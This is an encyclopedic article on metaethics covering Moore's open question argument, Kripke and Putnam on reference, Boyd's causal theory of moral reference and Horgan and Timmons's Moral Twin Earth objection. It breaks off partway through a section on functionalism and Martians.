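# Moral Twin Earth and Causal Theories of Moral Reference

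## How words refer to properties, and why moral naturalists need a theory of it

Moral Twin Earth is a thought experiment in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral language is about and whether moral claims can be true. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised it in the early 1990s. They describe two communities that use the word "good" in the same practical way, to choose, praise and blame, but different features of the world shape how each community applies it. Horgan and Timmons find it obvious that the two communities could still disagree about what is good. They take this to refute theories, especially Richard Boyd's, on which "good" refers to whatever natural feature of the world shapes its use. The argument grew out of two older debates, about whether "good" can be defined and about how a word like "water" comes to refer to one liquid rather than another.

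The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as the relation between an expression and what speakers use it to talk about. "Paris" refers to a city and "cat" to a kind of animal. A word like "poisonous" seems to refer to a property, a way that things can be. The debate over Moral Twin Earth is about which property, if any, "good" refers to. Two speakers' words co-refer when they refer to the same thing or property.

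A metasemantics is a theory of what makes words refer to what they do. It should explain, for example, why "cat" refers to cats. The sound of the word doesn't explain this, so the explanation must lie in some fact about speakers, cats, or the interactions between them. *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, by Tristram McPherson, separates two problems that a metasemantics should help with. The problem of semantic access is to explain how our use of a word such as "ought" lets us think and talk about obligations. The problem of epistemic access is to explain how that use ever puts us in a position to know anything about them.

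Both problems face moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts, largely independent of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, cruelty to prisoners is wrong even in a country where everybody approves of it. Naturalist moral realism adds that these moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives this as the most frequent sense of "moral naturalism". Nobody has a very good definition of "natural". One fallback in the encyclopedia is that natural facts are the ones science can tell us about, but philosophers don't agree on what counts as science either. Examples are clearer, such as how much pleasure an act causes, how long people live under a policy, and what people want.

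Naturalism appeals strongly to realists because, if moral facts lie outside everything the sciences study, it is hard to see how people could have access to them. Suppose instead, as hedonists do, that being good just is being pleasant. People talk about pleasure without difficulty and can usually tell when they feel it, and whatever explains this would also explain their access to goodness. But the hedonist has to justify identifying goodness with pleasantness, and one obvious way to do so is to define "good".

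### Moore's open question argument

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that every such definition fails. He wanted a definition to analyze the thing itself, rather than stipulate how to use a word or report how people commonly use it. We can define a horse in this sense because it has parts (legs, heart, liver) in a certain arrangement, and we can think of the arranged parts instead of the whole. Moore thought that goodness has no parts, so it can't be defined this way. He thought it was simple like yellow, which nobody can explain to a person who doesn't already know it.

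To show this he considered the alternatives: that "good" stands for something complex, or that it means nothing. Against complexity he took a definition that he thought fairly plausible, on which to be good is to be something we desire to desire, and he tested it like this:

1. Pick any thing A and ask, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" The question makes perfect sense, as much as "Is A good?" does.
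2. If the definition were correct, the question would mean, "Is the desire to desire A one of the things we desire to desire?"
3. Nobody who asks whether it is good to desire to desire A has anything so convoluted in mind.
4. So "good" and "what we desire to desire" express two different notions, even if exactly the same things turn out to fall under both.

One-word definitions have the same problem. A person who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore invited his readers to try this experiment on each proposed definition and predicted the same result every time. It is usually called the open question argument, after a phrase Moore gave to an impatient naturalist, who cuts off discussion by declaring that something "is not an open question". In McPherson's terms, "Is pleasure pleasant?" is closed because anyone who understands it knows the answer,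 while "Is pleasure good?" is open because a person can understand it perfectly and still be in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the same test works on "right" and "ought".

Another of Moore's arguments, less famous, comes closer to the subject of Moral Twin Earth. He complained, in effect, that defining "good" turns a moral disagreement into a verbal one. Suppose one philosopher defines "good" as pleasant, another defines it as desired, and each tries to prove the other wrong. Moore compared them to two men, one of whom says that a triangle is a circle and the other that it is a straight line. Neither can refute the other, because each has built his answer into his definition. The two philosophers are either doing psychology instead of ethics or arguing about how most people use a word, and Moore was sure that moral philosophers want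 more than that.

What the open question argument has to establish, if it is to hurt the naturalist, goes beyond a difference in meaning. With its steps laid out, it runs:

1. If "good" meant the same as some naturalistic expression N, then nobody who understood both could doubt that whatever is N is good.
2. For every N that anyone has proposed, people who understand both expressions can doubt it.
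3. So "good" does not mean the same as N.
4. If goodness were the very same property as N, then "good" would mean the same as N.
5. So goodness is not the property N.

This is a reconstruction, and scholars dispute how Moore's own reasoning went. Nicholas Shackel (2021), in *Constructing a Moorean 'Open Question' Argument*, thinks that the argument doesn't need the question to be open, only a thinker who compares two thoughts and finds them distinct. On either reading, the argument needs a step from distinct thoughts to distinct properties, and Moore hardly argued for it. The kind of definition he had in mind was already of the thing, not the word. He says that physicists may tell us which vibrations of light accompany yellow, but that these vibrations at most correspond to yellow and are not what we mean by the word. In his view, philosophers who find out what else is true of good things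 and then announce that they have found goodness itself make the same mistake as someone who identifies yellow with the vibrations. He called this the naturalistic fallacy.

Moore concluded that goodness is a non-natural property, though he later conceded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, that his attempts to explain "non-natural" were untenable. Others suspected that the question stays open because calling a thing good has a practical function that mere description lacks, and they used Moore's argument to support non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral sentences express attitudes rather than state facts.

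William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's argument begs the question, since a naturalist who believes that "good" means pleasant has no reason to grant that the question is open. Another objection is the paradox of analysis. If a correct analysis must be so obvious that nobody who understands it can doubt it, then no analysis is both true and informative, and Moore's test would rule out good definitions along with bad ones. McPherson takes this objection seriously, but he points out that convincing analyses of philosophically important concepts are very rare, in ethics as elsewhere. So a naturalist could reject Moore's reasoning and still lack a definition of "good".

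### Kripke on names and kinds

Moral naturalists found a way around Moore's argument in the philosophy of language. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argues against the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist, and could not tell him from Gell-Mann, can still refer to Feynman. Kripke proposes that speakers pass a name along a chain. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from them. A later speaker refers to the person first given the name as long as everyone in the chain meant to use it as the previous speaker did. Kripke called this a better picture rather than a theory, since he did not think he had given exact conditions for reference.

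*Naming and Necessity* also introduced the term "rigid designator" for a term that designates the same object in every possible world, that is, in every way things might have gone. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the President of the United States in 1970" is not, because Humphrey might have been President in 1970 but could not have been Nixon. A description can still help to attach a rigid term to its object. Kripke imagines someone who defines one metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. That person knows without measuring that the stick is a metre long then, yet it would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it beforehand. The description fixes what "one metre" refers to without giving its meaning.

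If *a* and *b* are both rigid and *a* = *b* is true, then both terms pick out the same object in every possible situation, so *a* = *b* could not have been false (leaving aside situations in which the object doesn't exist). This doesn't settle how we learn that the identity is true. "Hesperus" is a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and it took observation to learn that both are the planet Venus.

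Kripke thought that words for natural kinds behave like names. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, which nobody could have learned just by reflecting on the word "gold". We can imagine that the mountains that hold gold had held iron pyrites, "fool's gold", instead. We would describe this as a situation in which the mountains contained something else that looked like gold, not one in which gold was a compound. He made the same claim about properties, arguing that one body is hotter than another if and only if its molecules have the higher mean kinetic energy, and that this is necessary even though physicists had to discover it.

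### Putnam's Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam arrived at much the same view independently, and in the 1970s he gave it its best-known illustration. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The one important difference is that the liquid that fills its lakes and rivers, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O but a different substance, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures nobody could tell the two apart by looking or tasting, and people on Twin Earth call XYZ "water".

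Putnam then sets the case in about 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings, the same thoughts, and the same beliefs about what each calls "water". Putnam holds that even then Oscar's word referred to H2O and his double's referred to XYZ. Visitors from Earth who called the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes "water" would be making a mistake, which they would correct once they had done the chemistry. So what is in a speaker's head does not settle what the speaker's word refers to. McPherson adds that if Oscar says "My glass is full of water" and his double replies "Your glass is not full of water", their dispute is merely verbal, because they are talking about different liquids.

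The case also shows what it means for a word like "water" to be rigid. Suppose a teacher points to a glass and tells a child, "This is water." Putnam takes the lesson to be that water, in any possible situation, is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff *actually* in the glass. One could instead take water to be whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in that situation*. On that reading, if XYZ had filled our lakes and glasses, water would have been XYZ. On Putnam's, a world with XYZ in its lakes has no water in them, because the glass actually holds H2O. People can imagine chemists reporting some other formula, so it is conceivable that water is not H2O, but it isn't possible.

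Not everyone accepts Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth. John Searle thought we could keep using "water" for anything with the familiar surface properties, and researchers who have put such cases to ordinary speakers have had mixed results. Putnam later moved away from Kripke's claims about necessity and essence, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he could not keep his judgement about Twin Earth without them. The most important point for ethics is the more modest one that "water is H2O" is a truth discovered by inquiry, not a definition.

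### "Good" on the model of "water"

Moore's test can be applied to water. An English speaker in 1750 could have understood the word "water" as well as anyone without knowing whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so the question was open. By Moore's standard, this shows that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and perhaps they do. But water is H2O, so if the meanings do differ, two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. Moore therefore cannot infer distinct properties from distinct meanings. Heat raises the same problem for him, and heat is itself a property.

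Moore often compared goodness to yellowness. For Kripke, the way yellow things look to us fixes which property "yellow" refers to, and physicists then have to find out what that property is. So someone could agree with Moore that "yellow" cannot be defined and still think that yellowness is a physical property of surfaces.

This let naturalists concede that "good" has no definition in natural terms and still maintain that goodness is a natural property, whose nature people discover by moral and empirical inquiry, much as chemists discovered the nature of water. Someone who cannot tell whether pleasure is good may be in the same position as Oscar in 1750, who did not know that water is H2O.

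Goodness could be a natural property despite Moore's argument, but that is no evidence that it is one. The word "water" also has advantages that "good" seems to lack. A teacher can point to a glass of water, and chemists can explain what makes another sample the same liquid. Calling something water also doesn't imply that anyone should do anything. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential recent defences of Moore start here, with naturalists' difficulty in explaining the practical role of ethical concepts when people deliberate.

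A naturalist who wants "good" to work like "water" needs to explain what makes the word refer to one natural property out of the many that good things have. Boyd proposes that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates people's use of the word over time.

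## Boyd's theory that "good" refers to what regulates its use

Boyd's theory of reference belongs to a larger theory of how science works. Scientific realists hold that scientists can reach approximately true beliefs about things nobody can observe, such as atoms, and that these things are largely independent of anyone's theories about them. Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) defends the same view of morality. He claims only that people who accept his account of scientific knowledge should find moral realism controversial but not absurd.

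That account begins with the fact that scientists always rely on theories they already hold when they test new ones. They use these theories to design experiments and decide which hypotheses to take seriously, and they revise their measuring procedures when the theories change. Boyd thinks this method works only because the theories are roughly true, which lets scientists use them to find better ones. But then a word like "electron" has to keep its referent while people's beliefs about electrons change. If the accepted definition fixed the reference, scientists who corrected the definition would be talking about something else.

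### When a word refers to a property

Boyd says that, roughly, a term refers to a property if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. He lists some typical mechanisms, which the word "gold" illustrates.

People need a way to recognize at least the easy instances of a kind, and it has to govern how they use the term. A medieval goldsmith could rub a ring on a touchstone, compare its streak with that of known gold, and stop calling the ring gold if the two didn't match. People also pass on beliefs about the kind that are roughly true. An apprentice learned that gold doesn't tarnish and is heavier than lead. Both beliefs were true, whatever else his master thought about gold. People who can't tell gold from brass also defer to people who can, so what a buyer means by "gold" depends partly on the assayer's skill.

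None of these people had to know what gold is, and many had false beliefs about it. Alchemists, for example, thought they could make it from lead. Boyd requires only that the practice as a whole tend towards the truth over time, which allows for a lot of error.

The word must also give its users access to that property and not to others. Prospectors have often mistaken iron pyrites for gold, so pyrites has had some causal influence on what people call "gold". But "gold" doesn't refer to pyrites, because assayers reject it and much of what people have learned to say about gold is false of it.

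When all this is in place, Boyd says that the property regulates the use of the term and that the term gives its users "epistemic access" to the property. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, puts the condition for "good" more plainly. Roughly, there must be people who, in ordinary circumstances, are fairly good at finding out what is morally good, and their skill must show in what they call "good".

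Boyd's theory differs from Kripke's picture, in which speakers pass a name down a chain that starts with a baptism. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) explains that, on a baptismal version in ethics, "right" would refer to whatever property people first dubbed "right", as long as each later speaker meant to refer to what the previous one did. Boyd's theory doesn't require such a dubbing, and nobody can identify one.

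Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, thinks that this departure creates problems for Boyd. In Kripke's case of the mountains that hold fool's gold instead of gold, Geirsson argues, Boyd has to call the fool's gold gold, because it is what would regulate the use of "gold". The objection seems to conflate two groups of speakers. Fool's gold regulates the use of the word by people in the imagined situation, but we are the ones describing the case, and gold regulates our use. Geirsson also imagines that explorers find reptiles that look exactly like tigers, and he thinks that Boyd must count them as tigers. But appearance isn't all that regulates the word "tiger". Zoologists have many beliefs about tigers that would be false of a reptile, and other people defer to zoologists.

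### Goodness as a cluster

If "good" refers in the way "gold" does, there has to be something it refers to. Boyd doesn't expect this to be defined by a single property, as gold is by its atomic number. He thinks many of the kinds scientists study are what he calls homeostatic property clusters. In physiology, homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Boyd uses the word more broadly for any process that keeps a group of properties together.

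Health is one of his examples. Healthy people tend to sleep well, fight off infections and have the strength for a day's work. These features go together because some promote others and the same bodily processes sustain them all. The clustering also matters causally, since doctors can predict a good deal about a person from knowing she is healthy. Which features belong to health is a medical question that a dictionary definition doesn't settle, and the answers can be surprising, as when a man who feels perfectly well learns he has dangerously high blood pressure.

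Some people have only part of the cluster, and medical theory may not settle whether to call them healthy. Boyd doesn't think that better science would remove all of this vagueness. He imagines a statistical study that requires researchers to rank every patient as more or less healthy than every other, even where medical theory doesn't determine a ranking. They would try to draw the extra distinctions without biasing the results, which suggests that they would be inventing those distinctions, not finding them. His main example is biological species. A species that is splitting into two leaves populations in between, and a biologist who forced each of them into one species or the other would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

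Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of this kind. Its members are things that satisfy important human needs, including medical needs and the needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support one another. Certain social arrangements also hold them together, probably including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs of courtesy, and easy access to education. An action, policy or character trait is morally good to the extent that it tends to bring about these goods or strengthen the arrangements that hold them together.

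Suppose a town opens a free evening school where adults learn to read. They can follow the instructions on a medicine bottle and understand a lease before they sign it, so their health improves and they gain some control over their lives. They make friends in class. They also become better informed voters, who may vote to keep the school open. The school is good partly because it meets needs directly and partly because it strengthens something that helps people meet other needs. Many of the benefits go to people who never attend, such as the children of a mother who can now read the medicine bottle. This matters because the cluster Boyd has in mind is social. He claims not only that each person's own needs support one another, but also that meeting one person's needs tends to help other people meet theirs.

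The goods can still conflict. If the school took up every evening, its students would lose time with their families. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, comfort and handling compete if an engineer pushes any one of them too far, but they go together reasonably well in moderation. A good engineer balances them and looks for inventions that allow more of all of them. For Boyd, a good society does the same with human goods.

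Which goods belong to the cluster and what holds them together are empirical questions. Boyd thinks people have partly answered them by living under different institutions. People learned how much they need art only after some societies had produced classes with the leisure for it. He says the first limited democracies made it possible to see how morally peculiar slavery was. Writing in 1982, he added that socialist societies were only beginning to supply evidence about equality.

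Boyd calls this view homeostatic consequentialism. It is consequentialist because it judges actions by what they tend to bring about, but not utilitarian, since it doesn't reduce the human goods to one quantity such as happiness. He offers it as a worked example and expects defenders of other moral theories could use the same strategy. He also admits that it rests on optimistic claims about human beings. If the goods do not support one another, there is no such cluster for "good" to refer to.

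### How people with opposed moral views can share a subject

Even if the cluster exists, something has to connect it to the word "good". Boyd thinks evolution and ordinary psychology explain why people can recognize many of their own and other people's needs. He even thinks moral knowledge is easier to explain than chemical knowledge, because seventeenth-century chemists had no reliable way of arriving at the idea that matter consists of particles and were right only by luck. He also argues that, when translating a foreign language, we identify its moral words by looking for the ones people use when they discuss what benefits and harms human beings.

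Boyd also answers the complaint that natural facts can't motivate anyone. He argues that most people learn how others are faring by imagining themselves in their place, and that the same sympathy makes them care about what they learn. People who are indifferent to morality therefore tend to be worse at moral judgement. He grants that this link between moral knowledge and motivation is a contingent fact about human psychology. A con artist might read people accurately without caring about them, and a rational being of another kind might know every moral fact and be unmoved.

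The obvious objection is that people disagree greatly about what is good, and many have believed that goodness depends on God's will, which Boyd considers a serious mistake. He replies that Newtonians were badly wrong about the structure of space and time, yet they were still talking about mass, because mass was causally connected to what they said about it. Similarly, biologists before Darwin attributed the design of plants and animals to God but learned an enormous amount about anatomy. If a person who thinks that goodness is obedience to God also tends to call things good when they help people, Boyd can say that she refers to the same property as an atheist does but has a false theory about it.

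Boyd requires that the human goods regulate moral talk to an appreciable extent in every culture where moral inquiry takes place. He doesn't require that cultures start equally close to the truth or have the same prejudices. Two traditions could reach a point where no shared method would settle a dispute between them, even though the dispute had a right answer that people in either tradition might eventually find.

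Boyd tests this on a harder case, the divine right of kings. He accepts that the well-being of kings and aristocrats, not human well-being, shaped what people in the sixteenth century said about that right. But he argues that the doctrine could serve kings only because people already connected talk of rights with the satisfaction of real needs. Otherwise, calling the king's power a right would have impressed nobody. He makes the same point about racist theories of intelligence, which could serve their purpose only because people used the word "intelligence" for something real in other contexts.

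Sometimes, though, people may not all be talking about exactly one thing. For such cases, Boyd borrows the idea of partial denotation from the philosopher Hartry Field. Field's example was Newton's word "mass". Physicists after Einstein distinguish rest mass, which doesn't depend on how fast a body moves, from relativistic mass, which does. Newton's word fitted each of them in some respects, and Field saw no fact that would make it refer to one rather than the other. He proposed that it partially denoted both. A Newtonian statement about mass is then true if it is true of both, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

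"Good" could turn out this way if human nature allowed two stable ways of balancing the human goods, each badly neglecting some of them, and no future politics could combine the two. Moral philosophers' most stubborn disagreements might then come from using one word for two things, and philosophers would have to separate its senses. Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism as people usually understand it, though moral words would still refer to something real. Boyd (2003) again leaves room for partial denotation in *Finite beings, finite goods*, a reply to Robert Merrihew Adams, who bases ethics on a transcendent good. Adams rejects naturalism, but he wrote in *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (2003) that the reply developed what was already the most plausible and promising version of naturalist moral realism.

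### Brink's functional properties

Like Boyd, David Brink is a naturalist realist who rejects Moore's step from distinct meanings to distinct properties, but he says more about what kind of property goodness is. He thinks goodness is a functional property, which a thing has because of what it does rather than what it is made of. Being poisonous is a simple example, since arsenic and cyanide have little in common chemically but both kill people. In a passage quoted in Horgan and Timmons (1996), *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Brink suggests that moral properties are the ones that bear on whether human beings survive and flourish. Very different policies can then be good, as long as they contribute to people's needs, wants and capacities.

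Brink leaves it to the best moral theory to say exactly what that function is. People look for this theory by adjusting their general principles, their judgements about particular cases and their non-moral beliefs until they all fit together, a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Horgan and Timmons show how such a theory could define its own moral terms, using a procedure that Ned Block adapted from David Lewis. Suppose, absurdly, that the whole theory T were this: "Whatever is good tends to meet human needs, and virtuous people tend to bring about what is good." The definition takes three steps:

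1. Replace each moral term with a variable, so that goodness becomes x₁ and virtue becomes x₂.
2. Say that there are properties that fit the result: whatever has x₁ tends to meet human needs, and people who have x₂ tend to bring about things that have x₁.
3. Define a good thing as one that has the property in the x₁ position.

In symbols, with o₁, …, oₘ for the theory's non-moral terms:

y is good if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂, o₁, …, oₘ) and y has x₁]

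No moral word remains on the right-hand side. A two-clause theory would not single out one property, since many kinds of things tend to meet human needs. A full moral theory would connect its moral terms to so many non-moral facts that, with luck, only one property would fit each position.

Geirsson reports that Brink later worried about causal theories on which history fixes the reference of "good", because they would require people to settle moral disputes by finding out what the first users of the word had in mind. This objection is strong against a baptismal theory but weaker against Boyd's, whose condition depends on which property people's moral reasoning tends to get right. Still, Brink proposed a different account, on which a natural property regulates a person's use of a moral term if, once all her beliefs were in equilibrium, her use of the term would depend on whether she believed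 that a thing had the property. Geirsson objects that this makes reference depend too much on belief, because people with perfectly coherent beliefs could still be wrong about which things have the property.

### The two theses that Horgan and Timmons extract

Horgan and Timmons turn Boyd's theory into two short claims, which are the target of their argument:

- **The causal regulation thesis:** for every moral term there is one natural property, and only one, that causally regulates how human beings use the term.
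- **Causal semantic naturalism:** every moral term rigidly designates the natural property that regulates its use in this way.

They also combine Boyd's view with Brink's, so that the regulating property is a functional one. They quote Boyd's condition at length before stating the theses, and acknowledge in a note that he may not have intended exactly this view.

One of Horgan and Timmons's additions to Boyd's theory is the claim that moral terms are rigid. They infer it from his comparison of moral terms with natural-kind terms, and they acknowledge in a note that he may not have meant moral terms to be rigid. Geirsson complains that their theses mention a single property where Boyd has a cluster. The complaint seems weak, because Boyd treats the whole cluster as defining one property, goodness. But the words "only one" in the theses do exclude partial denotation, which Boyd accepts as a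 possibility.

The most important omission from the theses is Boyd's requirement that what people say using a term tends to become truer of the property that regulates its use. The theses don't specify what regulation involves, and they drop Boyd's restriction to "nondegenerate" cases. Väyrynen, who defends Boyd against Moral Twin Earth on this basis, takes the restriction to mean that people must start with roughly true beliefs and use roughly reliable methods. Without these conditions, "regulates" could mean any steady causal influence on what people say, and the comfort of aristocrats would be a candidate for what "right" referred to in the sixteenth century. Requiring a tendency towards truth excludes it, because what people said about rights did not tend to become truer of the comfort of aristocrats.

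## Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth argument

R. M. Hare raised a similar objection to naturalism in 1952, before anyone had proposed a causal theory of moral reference. In *The Language of Morals* he imagines a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. According to the book, the cannibals' word for "good" happens to be "good". The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and have collected more scalps than most. They find his taste odd, but they understand him because they can tell that he uses the word to commend people, as they do.

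Suppose that "good" got its meaning from the features people go by when they apply it. For the missionary it would mean something like "gentle", and for the cannibals something like "rich in scalps". If the missionary said that a certain warrior was not good and the cannibals said that he was, both sides would be right and would have nothing to argue about. But they obviously do disagree. Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, sums up Hare's point by saying that people who disagree must be talking about the same thing. If the meaning of "good" were mainly descriptive, people with very different standards would be talking about different things.

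Hare concluded that the main meaning of "good" is prescriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, for him, a statement is prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, if necessary with the help of some facts. Someone who says "This is a good knife" is telling anyone choosing a knife to choose this one. Where people agree on standards for knives, the sentence also comes to imply that the knife is sharp, which is its descriptive meaning. The missionary and the cannibals share only the prescriptive meaning of "good", but that is enough for them to disagree.

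Hare's story is not a problem for Boyd, who denies that the features people use to apply a word determine what it refers to. Alchemists and modern chemists used different features to identify gold but still referred to the same metal. So the missionary and the cannibals could be referring to the same property, with the cannibals badly wrong about who has it. A counterexample to Boyd's theory needs two communities in which different properties regulate the use of "good". Horgan and Timmons described such a case in 1991.

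### Two planets and a surgeon

Horgan and Timmons begin by granting that one family of natural properties regulates everyone's moral judgements on Earth, even though people there disagree widely about morality. Merli wonders why they concede this, and notes that they present their argument as decisive whatever turns out to be true of disagreement on Earth. They also suppose that the property regulating "good" is a consequentialist one, property C. Roughly, an act has C if it maximizes happiness.

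Horgan and Timmons imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, with the same geography and people who speak what sounds like English. Its inhabitants use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They use these words when they think about one another's well-being, they tend to do what they call good, and they usually treat an action's goodness as a very important reason for doing it. "Good" therefore has the same normative role there as here, meaning that it plays the same part in guiding choice, praise, blame and resentment. Explorers from Earth would readily translate the local "good" as our "good".

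But on Moral Twin Earth a different property, D, regulates the word. D is a deontological property that an act has, roughly, if it conforms to a universal moral law. Horgan and Timmons suggest that the difference might come from temperament, since people there may feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less so. C and D must overlap a good deal, since moral talk works so similarly on the two planets, and most ordinary acts of kindness and honesty presumably have both properties.

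Horgan and Timmons use "regulation" in Boyd's sense. What the people of Moral Twin Earth say about goodness tends, over time, to become truer of D, just as what we say tends to become truer of C, so they are not careless observers of C. C also exists on their planet, whereas H2O is missing from Putnam's Twin Earth. McPherson notes that C can be present on Moral Twin Earth as long as it doesn't regulate what people there call "good".

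The two practices cannot match in every detail, however. As Merli argues, regulation works through how people investigate, argue and defer to one another. If two communities in the same circumstances did all of this identically, they would end up saying the same things, and the same property would regulate their words. So when Horgan and Timmons say that "good" works the same way on both planets, they can only mean that it has the same normative role. They also can't stipulate that it has the same meaning, because that is what they need to show. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, is careful to call the words on the other planet "(allegedly) moral terms".

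An act could have C but lack D. For example, a surgeon might have five patients who will die without transplants, and could save them by killing a healthy man who has come in for a check-up and using his organs. If, implausibly, nobody would ever find out and the killing would lead to more happiness than letting the five die, it would have C. It would still lack D if the moral law forbids killing an innocent person as a means of saving others.

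Ruth, from Earth, and Otto, from Moral Twin Earth, both know all this. Ruth says, "Killing him would be good," and Otto says, "Killing him would not be good." On the theory that Horgan and Timmons attribute to Boyd, Ruth's word "good" refers to C and Otto's refers to D, so both statements are true and they do not contradict each other. The same is true of Oscar and his double when they argue over the glass of water.

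But Ruth and Otto do seem to disagree. Ruth thinks the surgeon should go ahead, and Otto thinks he should not. If they sat on the hospital's ethics committee and a philosopher told them that different properties regulated their words, they would hardly consider the matter settled.

### The argument and its evidence

The case gives Horgan and Timmons the following argument:

1. Each moral term refers to the one natural property that causally regulates its use.
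2. On Earth, C regulates the use of "good". On Moral Twin Earth, D does.
3. So Ruth's "good" refers to C, and Otto's refers to D.
4. If so, Ruth's claim and Otto's denial do not conflict, and their dispute is merely verbal.
5. But the dispute is not merely verbal. Ruth and Otto really disagree.
6. So premise 1 is false.

The argument does not require Moral Twin Earth to be real, because a metasemantics has consequences for what people would refer to in situations that never arise. Naturalists readily draw such consequences about "water."

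Premise 4 depends on the assumption, which McPherson makes explicit, that two people disagree in substance, rather than verbally, only if they use the same concept. He adds that realists who want a single moral truth for everyone must also treat moral concepts as non-relative, meaning that each concept refers to the same thing whoever uses it. The concept expressed by "now", by contrast, is relative, because the time it refers to depends on when somebody uses it.

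Horgan and Timmons distinguish two ways a theory can make a disagreement disappear. If Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith says that the national president is not a crook, they may be talking about the presidents of two countries. They share a language and a concept, and both may be right. Horgan and Timmons call this treatment of a word standard relativism about that word. A conceptual relativist about a word holds that two groups' uses of it differ too much in meaning for either group to translate the other's. Putnam's view is a form of conceptual relativism about "water" as used on Earth and Twin Earth.

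Horgan and Timmons accept both of these treatments. They call relativism chauvinistic when it implies that people who really disagree do not disagree, because it ties the meaning of a word too closely to the way one person or group uses it. They charge Boyd with chauvinistic conceptual relativism. If he is right about reference, Earth's moral standards are part of what "good" means on Earth, and Otto can't contradict them.

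Horgan and Timmons support premise 5 with what people say about the case, and they compare this evidence to linguists' use of speakers' sense of grammar. If English speakers find a sentence ungrammatical, that is evidence, often very strong, about the rules of English, though other evidence could outweigh it.

The judgement that Ruth and Otto disagree would be weaker evidence without the comparison with "water". A defender of Boyd could say that people may be slow to call any dispute verbal when both sides use the same word. The comparison is a good reply. Few readers of Putnam's story insist that Oscar and his double disagree about the glass. Once they learn that one planet has H2O and the other XYZ, most accept that the two are talking about different liquids, and a debate between the planets over which liquid is really water would seem silly. So people can look past a shared sound and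 give the verdict that a causal theory predicts. When Horgan and Timmons give them the same kind of information about "good", they give the opposite verdict.

Horgan and Timmons think the best explanation of this judgement is that competent speakers grasp how their words work, even if they couldn't state it. Speakers let chemistry settle what "water" refers to, but they do not let the regulating property settle what "good" refers to. Väyrynen, who thinks Boyd can escape the objection, similarly describes its essence as the claim that causal theories are plausible for proper names and natural-kind terms but not for moral terms. Because this is an inference to the best explanation, a critic can accept that people make the judgement and still resist the conclusion by explaining the judgement better. People might, for instance, lose track of the stipulation about D and picture Otto as talking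 about our subject and getting it wrong. Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, points out that the argument relies on intuitions twice, first about Putnam's original case and then about the moral one. When Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the relevant intuitions, Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

The same contrast let Horgan and Timmons revive Moore's open question argument in 1992. Moore's version fails against Boyd because Boyd doesn't claim that "good" has the same meaning as any natural description. But Boyd's theory, as they state it, should close a different question. If someone understands the word "water" and knows that H2O regulates people's use of it, she can't doubt that a liquid made of H2O is water. But if she learns that property C regulates people's use of "good", she can still wonder whether an act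 that has C is good, and a person who condemned the surgeon would want to say no. The new test improves on Moore's because ignorance of science can't keep the question open when the question itself includes the relevant discovery.

Horgan and Timmons also used Moral Twin Earth for a metaphysical purpose. Philosophers generally agree that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. J. L. Mackie thought that if moral facts were objective, their dependence on natural facts would be very strange. Realists answered that mental and biological facts also depend on physical facts and that nobody finds this strange. In Merli's summary, Horgan and Timmons reply that such dependence always needs an explanation, and that the explanation available in the other cases doesn't work for morality. Anything made of H2O must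 be water partly because we use "water" to refer to whatever has the chemical make-up of the stuff in our lakes. If "good" doesn't refer in that way, a naturalist needs another explanation of why an act with C must be good.

### Humans and Martians

In 1996 Horgan and Timmons reached the same conclusion with a different argument, drawn from the philosophy of mind, which explains why they speak of chauvinism. Some philosophers had identified each mental state with a type of brain state. Functionalists objected that Martians made of silicon might have beliefs and desires without anything like our neurons, and that it seemed chauvinistic to deny them minds because of what they were made of. Functionalists instead defined a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that damage to the body typically causes and that typically makes people cry out.

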